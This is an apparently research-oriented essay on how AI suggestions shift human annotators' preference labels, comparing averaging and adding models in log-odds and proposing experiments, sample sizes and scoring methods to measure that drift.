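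Participants' private views also shifted toward "more sad". They gave a first answer before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, and these first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last, compared with 49.9% before they started working with it. People who saw human answers and knew they were human showed no such change. This supports the version of the loop in which private views move, at least within one session. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the change lasts.

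Unlike the model in the averaging equations, the network exaggerated the bias of the people it learned from, choosing "more sad" 65.3% of the time. The cause seems to be noise in the labels. When the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it always chose "more sad", the best single guess. A network trained on accurate labels with the same slight bias reproduced that bias without enlarging it. Noisy preference labels could similarly exaggerate bias in a model that always picks the more likely winner.

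In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overstated it by 25 percentage points on average. Their own estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's, rose by about two points after 30 trials, and by about five in a longer follow-up. An algorithm with equally large errors in random directions caused no such bias.

A third experiment tested a judgment closer to opinion than the face and dot tasks, which have right answers. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32.4% of the time before seeing AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, and 38.2% of the time afterward. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no significant change.

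Despite its title, the paper doesn't test a complete loop, because nobody retrained the network on data from the people it had influenced. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested one in a simulation. A language model summarised the beliefs of 100 simulated people, who were also language models and who updated their beliefs after reading the summary. Their opinions became extremely concentrated. The researchers also found that the diversity of real users' messages to GPT models dropped after some new versions came out, though it rose in other cases. New versions can change how people use a chatbot for many reasons.

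Spiro looked for a similar influence on forecasters at Metaculus, a prediction website, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd moved an estimated 2.3% of the way to the models' forecasts (95% confidence interval −2.7% to 7.3%), after adjusting for movement towards the true outcome. This result is compatible with no influence or a small one. The forecasts came from later models than the ones people could have consulted at the time.

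Experiments have shown that people's judgments can shift together and that their private views can change, but not yet for preferences between two responses. The shrinking gap and the 62.5% mixture remain predictions of the averaging model.

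## Fitting and testing an influence model on preference labels

One way to apply weighted averaging to a choice between two responses is to average how strongly an annotator leans towards A. If the annotator would choose A with probability P, the log-odds of that choice are:

u = ln(P / (1 − P))

Zero means an even chance, positive values favour A and negative values favour B. The score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula is on the same scale. If the suggestion also has a position on this scale, s, the averaging formula becomes:

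new u = u + a × (s − u)

The new probability of choosing A is then 1 / (1 + e^−(new u)).

Suppose influenceability is 0.3 and the suggestion favours B with a strength of −2 in log-odds, equivalent to an 88% chance of choosing B. On a close pair, where u is 0.4, the annotator moves to 0.4 + 0.3 × (−2.4), or −0.32. The chance of choosing A falls from 60% to 42%, so B becomes the more likely label. On a clear pair, where u is 2, the annotator moves further, to 0.8, but still has a 69% chance of choosing A, down from 88%.

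Log-odds also reflect how people treat probabilities near the extremes. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes evidence that a change from 99% to 100% seems larger to people than one from 33% to 34%. In log-odds, the step from 98% to 99% is about 16 times the step from 33% to 34%.

This version of the model is constructed from parts that have precedents, but it has not been validated on annotators. *Learning without Recall* (2015) models people as combining their neighbours' beliefs by geometric averaging, which for two options is the same as averaging log-odds. It traces the idea to the logarithmic pooling that Gilardoni and Clayton studied.

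### Averaging or adding

A simpler rule is that every suggestion of B lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whatever the annotator thought before. If that amount is 0.72, the two rules agree on the close pair but not on the others:

| Annotator's first leaning | Chance of A before | After averaging | After adding −0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strongly A (u = 4) | 98% | 90% | 96% |
| Strongly A (u = 2) | 88% | 69% | 78% |
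| Slightly A (u = 0.4) | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Strongly B (u = −2) | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Very strongly B (u = −3) | 5% | 6% | 2% |

Adding follows from Bayes' rule if the annotator treats the suggestion as new evidence. If they believe that the model picks the better response 67% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to their own, a suggestion of B should lower their log-odds for A by ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7, on every pair. Averaging makes more sense if the annotator treats the suggestion as a second estimate of how much better one response is. By the formula in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, someone who gives a source a weight of 0.3 treats it as 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, times as precise as their own view.

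Data on confident annotators would distinguish the two rules. Researchers could take pairs on which people choose A 88% of the time unaided, show a suggestion of B, and see whether the share choosing A falls to about 69% or 78%. With 400 independent labels, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the two predictions would be easy to tell apart. The rules also differ for people who already prefer B: a suggestion of B that is weaker than their own preference should move them slightly towards A under averaging, but make them surer of B under adding.

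The existing evidence tends to favor adding. Averaging predicts nearly equal drops for the close and clear pairs (18 and 19 points), but Vodrahalli and colleagues found that confident people were less likely to change their answers. Schultze and colleagues found that advice close to people's own answers made them more confident, which also seems consistent with adding. Neither experiment used preferences, though, and a third possibility is that confident people might simply ignore advice more often.

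Whether an AI model's suggestion is shown as a number or in words may affect how annotators combine it with their own view. In the eight studies in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, with 7,334 participants, people who saw several advisers' numerical forecasts typically averaged them. When advisers used words, people were more likely to treat each opinion as further evidence, so two advisers who both said "likely" could add up to "very likely". The studies tested how people combine several advisers' opinions, which is not quite the same as combining a suggestion with one's own view, but "88% for B" and "B is probably better" might still need different models.

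Researchers don't have to choose a rule in advance. They can fit a straight line:

new u = slope × u + shift

Adding gives a slope of 1, while averaging gives a slope of 1 − a (0.7 in the example) and a shift of a × s (−0.6). *Decision-aid or Controller?* uses the same two-parameter curve to describe how people distort probabilities. Random variation in the first label also flattens the slope, so researchers have to compare this slope with the one for pairs that people label twice without a suggestion.

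### What before-and-after choices can't separate

Suppose a project finds that a suggestion of B lowers the share choosing A from 60% to 42% on close pairs. The shift in log-odds is then −0.72, but many combinations of influenceability and suggestion strength would produce it:

| Influenceability (a) | Strength of the suggestion (s) | Close pair after the suggestion | Prediction for the clear pair |
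|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | 42% | 42% |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.3 | −2 | 42% | 69% |
| 0.15 | −4.4 | 42% | 74% |
| Almost 0 | Extremely strong | 42% | 78% |

Easily influenced people who see a mild suggestion give the same labels on this pair as stubborn people who see a strong one. The last row is the same as the adding rule, so adding is an extreme case of averaging.

A second kind of pair resolves the ambiguity. If the clear pair moves from 2 to 0.8 while the close pair moves from 0.4 to −0.32, the slope is (0.8 + 0.32) / (2 − 0.4), or 0.7. Influenceability is then 1 − 0.7, or 0.3, and the suggestion's strength is −2. This assumes the suggestion was equally strong for both pairs. Displaying the same confidence for both would help ensure that, although annotators may not take a displayed 88% literally.

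The calculation also requires u, which a single choice of A doesn't reveal, because someone with a 60% chance of choosing A and someone with an 88% chance will both usually choose it. If many people label the same pair, their votes give an average, but individuals may differ from it. Asking one person repeatedly gives that person's own value, provided they don't just repeat an answer they remember.

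Graded ratings reduce the number of labels needed, because each one gives some information about the strength of a preference. Repeated pairs can then show how strong a preference each grade represents. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* retest, people repeated their "slightly better" and "much better" preferences at rates that correspond to log-odds of 0.35 and 1.04, so a "much better" label counted for about three times as much as a "slightly better" one. This ratio is very uncertain because it comes from only 29 and 46 comparisons.

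The researchers found the slight preferences so inconsistent that they tested their reward models only on the "much better" labels, which left 291 pairs. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a study of drift should keep the slight preferences, because suggestions probably change those most.

A continuous slider records finer differences, but an answer of 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to cap it. Capping it at 98% gives log-odds of 3.9, while capping it at 99.9% gives 6.9. If many annotators use the ends of the slider, the choice of cap could change the estimated slope considerably.

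### Personal influenceability fitted to likes and dislikes

There is a precedent for estimating influenceability from choices about taste. Grabowicz, Romero-Ferrero and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Social Influence in the Online Realm*, had people watch videos on copies of YouTube where the researchers controlled which comments appeared. In the main experiment, 1,391 people rated how much they liked each video, and the software tracked which comments they had on their screens. The researchers used this formula, with the symbols changed here to avoid confusion with a and s:

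P(like) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v + k × n))

Here v is how appealing the video is without comments, n is the number of positive comments a person read minus the number of negative ones, and k is how far each comment moves that person. Each comment adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, so this is the adding rule. The value of k isn't a fraction of a distance, so it can't be compared with an influenceability of 0.3.

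In an earlier version of the paper, *An experimental study of opinion influenceability* (2015), the researchers gave every participant a personal k and every video its own v. They fitted all the values together by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that made the observed answers most probable. Participants gave no answer before reading comments, so the researchers used v in place of a first answer. The method could therefore also work for pre-filled preference labels. However, it uses the same v for everyone, even though people's tastes in videos differ.

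As a check, the researchers compared each person's k with how much that person reported agreeing with other people's feedback. The correlation was 0.30, which is weaker support than it seems because each participant watched only seven videos. Someone whose tastes happened to match the comments on most of them would get a high k and truthfully report agreeing with the comments, even if the comments had no effect. Predicting each person's opinion of an eighth video would have been a better test.

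The later version divides viewers into two groups instead of giving each person their own k. One group ignores comments, and the other has a k of 0.8. If someone in the second group had a 50% chance of liking a video, seeing three more positive comments than negative ones would raise that chance to 92%. The second group made up between 5% and 40% of viewers, depending on the video. The same people watched several videos, so some were presumably open to influence on one video but not another.

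The experiment also shows how identification can fail. When the researchers fitted two groups to each video separately, the best fit for most of the 14 videos was close to a step, with nearly everyone in the influenceable group switching at a particular balance of comments. The researchers could estimate where the step was but not how steep it was, so very different values of v and k fitted equally well as long as their ratio stayed the same. Participants had answered on a 200-point scale, and fitting those answers directly might have helped, but the researchers first reduced each one to positive or negative.

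### A test on preference labels

A test of averaging on preference labels could work as follows:

1. Choose pairs that range from close to clear, judging by the votes of people who saw no suggestions.
2. Ask annotators to label each pair on a graded scale, and lock these first labels.
3. Show each pair again later, after other pairs have come in between. At random, show a third of them with no suggestion, a third with a suggestion from an AI model, and a third with the same kind of suggestion attributed to another annotator. Randomise whether the suggestion is A or B.
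4. Ask for a second label on the same scale.
5. Fit the models to two thirds of the pairs, then use them to predict the second labels on the rest.

The pairs with no suggestion serve as the control. Randomising the direction of the suggestion matters because a model's real picks are related to the quality of the responses. If the model picks B because A contains a mistake, some annotators will notice the mistake on their second reading and switch to B without influence from the model.

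However, random picks would often contradict annotators on obvious cases, and annotators might start ignoring them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two boxes contained more dots and gave them advice from four virtual advisers. Even people who never learned the right answers were influenced more by advisers who were right 80% of the time than by those who were right 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that people judge an adviser partly by whether the adviser agrees with them when they feel sure. It would therefore be better to use pairs on which capable models disagree and show one model's pick, chosen at random.

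This also lets the researchers tell annotators truthfully where each suggestion comes from. If earlier annotators disagreed about the same pairs, a real person and a real model will both have made each pick. Because every annotator sees suggestions from both sources, the researchers could also check whether the people who follow a model are the same people who follow their peers.

Annotators may put little effort into a first label if they know they can revise it. Pescetelli and Yeung dealt with this by giving no advice on ten of every 50 trials and making the first answer final on those trials. A preference project could do the same with some pairs, in addition to the pairs that annotators label twice without a suggestion.

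*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) already used locked first labels. This benchmark tests how AI agents handle plausible but wrong results from their tools in online shopping tasks. To check their automatic labels against human judgment, the researchers had six participants each review 50 of 100 agent runs, with three reviewers per run. Participants first recorded whether the agent had solved the task and whether it had noticed a problem with its data. The software then locked these answers and revealed the automatic labels with explanations, and participants marked each label "agree", "disagree" or "unsure".

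The majority blind answer matched the automatic label on 76% of runs for task success and 87% for noticing a problem. After the reveal, reviewers agreed with the label 84% and 89% of the time. The differences don't measure drift, because the first pair of figures counts majority votes and the second counts individual responses. We can still estimate a range for task success. All three reviewers gave the same blind answer on 80 of the 100 runs, so between 208 and 248 of the 300 individual blind answers matched the label. After the reveal, reviewers agreed with it 252 times, so agreement rose by between 1 and 15 percentage points.

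Accepting someone else's label as reasonable is different from changing one's own, so even that isn't quite drift. Zhang and colleagues warn that the explanations may have influenced the later responses, and they treat the blind answers as their main evidence. Asking participants to answer the original questions again, with a control group that saw no automatic labels, would have turned this check into a small drift experiment.

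### Annotators who never give a first label

To measure how far annotators move, the test needs a label from each of them before they see the model's answer. As *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) points out, a final answer close to the model's could come from someone who moved a long way or from someone who started close to it. But committing to a first answer may make people move less.

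In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists each examine 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI tool's conclusions from the start, and the other eight saw them only after recording their own diagnoses. Those eight then changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI.

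The radiologists who saw the AI's conclusions from the start followed them more closely. The tool flagged a finding if its confidence was at least 60%, so the researchers could compare findings just above and just below this threshold. A flag raised the chance of a radiologist reporting the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points when it was visible from the start, and by an estimated 11 points when it appeared after a first answer. A labelling project that shows a model's pick only above a set confidence level could use the same method on its existing data.

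The study had so few radiologists that the size of the difference is uncertain. Fogliato and colleagues cite mixed results from experiments with non-experts. In one, answering before seeing the advice reduced reliance on wrong advice, while another found no difference. But if preference labels behave like the radiologists' diagnoses, a before-and-after test could detect less than half of the drift that pre-filled labels cause.

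The test should therefore include a separate group that labels each pair only once, with members randomly assigned to see a suggestion or not on each pair. If a model fitted to the before-and-after group underestimates the drift in this group, the model needs a correction before anyone uses it for pre-filled labels.

### How many labels each annotator needs

It takes far more labels to measure one person's influenceability than to measure a group's. If an annotator truly changes 30% of their labels when a suggestion contradicts them, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7 / n), where n is the number of such suggestions. Drift is harder to measure, because the researcher also has to subtract that person's flip rate without a suggestion, taken here to be 20%:

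| Pairs in each condition | Standard error of the 30% flip rate | Standard error of the drift |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 points | 16 points |
| 32 | 8.1 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |

With 15 pairs in each condition, an annotator whose true drift is ten points could easily appear to have a drift of zero or 25 points. Even with 100 pairs, the margin of error is wide. Researchers also need more pairs than the table shows, because a randomly chosen suggestion contradicts the first label only about half the time. To get 100 contradictions, they need about 200 pairs with suggestions.

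Pescetelli and Yeung obtained 500 trials per person, but their participants saw the dots for only 160 milliseconds. Reading two chatbot responses can take minutes, so labelling several hundred pairs twice would take each annotator days. That may be feasible for a project with permanent staff, but not for one that hires crowdworkers for half an hour. Graded labels would somewhat reduce the number of pairs needed.

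Imprecise values also make correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose annotators' true flip rates for AI suggestions and for peer suggestions each have a standard deviation of ten points, and the correlation between the two rates is 0.8. With 15 contradictions from each source, the measured correlation would be only about 0.33, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that how much peers influence an annotator is a poor predictor of how much AI does. With 100 from each, it would be about 0.66.

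One remedy is to pull each person's estimate towards the group's average, more strongly when there is less data on that person. If someone changes eight of 15 labels (53%) in a group that averages 30%, and the members' true rates have the same ten-point spread, the best estimate for that person is about 40%. This should reduce overfitting like that in the guessing games.

Estimating the group's average flip rate takes much less work from each annotator. If 200 annotators each see 15 contradicting suggestions, the standard error of the average is around one percentage point, or somewhat more if annotators differ a lot. Researchers could therefore estimate the typical drift, and tell whether an averaging or an adding model describes it better, long before they could draw reliable conclusions about a particular annotator.

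### Rival models and the score

Averaging with personal values should have to beat simpler models as well as more flexible ones:

| Model | What it predicts for the second label |
|---|---|
| No influence | Labels change only as often as they do without a suggestion |
| Common addition | Each suggestion shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount |
| Common averaging | Everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the suggestion |
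| Personal averaging | Each annotator moves their own fraction of the way |
| Two groups | Some annotators ignore suggestions, and the rest share one value |
| Activation and integration | One formula predicts whether a person moves, and another how far |
| Acceptance rule | The chance of accepting a contradicting suggestion depends on how confident the annotator and the model are |

The last two have been used in research on AI advice. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022) fitted a small neural network to each of the two stages, using data in which people changed their answers about half the time. Neural networks need more data than a single fraction does, but they can capture patterns it can't, such as people ignoring weak advice but following strong advice. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) used an acceptance rule to simulate people's responses to an AI that disagreed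 with them.

The comparison between personal and common averaging is the most important test of the idea that each person has one influenceability number. Beating the no-influence model would only show that suggestions have some effect.

Log loss is a suitable score. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the label the annotator chose, and lower is better. Suppose the averaging model gives A a 69% chance on a clear pair and the adding model gives it 78%. If the annotator chooses A, their losses are 0.37 and 0.25. If the annotator chooses B, they are 1.17 and 1.51, so the more confident prediction is penalized more when it is wrong. Counting correct predictions would score the two models equally, because both predict A.

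The no-influence model in the table uses the flip rate from pairs without suggestions because a model that gave label changes zero probability would have infinite log loss the first time an annotator changed a label. Using this rate also prevents the other models from getting credit for changes that would have happened anyway.

The averaging and adding models will probably have similar scores. If the true share choosing A is 69%, the averaging model's expected loss is only about 0.02 per label lower than the adding model's. Researchers should therefore compare the models on the same held-out labels and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole annotators, since one person's labels are not independent.

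Researchers should also compare the predicted and actual share of annotators who choose A on each held-out pair, because a reward model learns from these shares. If the influence model makes small errors in the same direction for every annotator, it could predict the wrong majority choice with little effect on the log loss.
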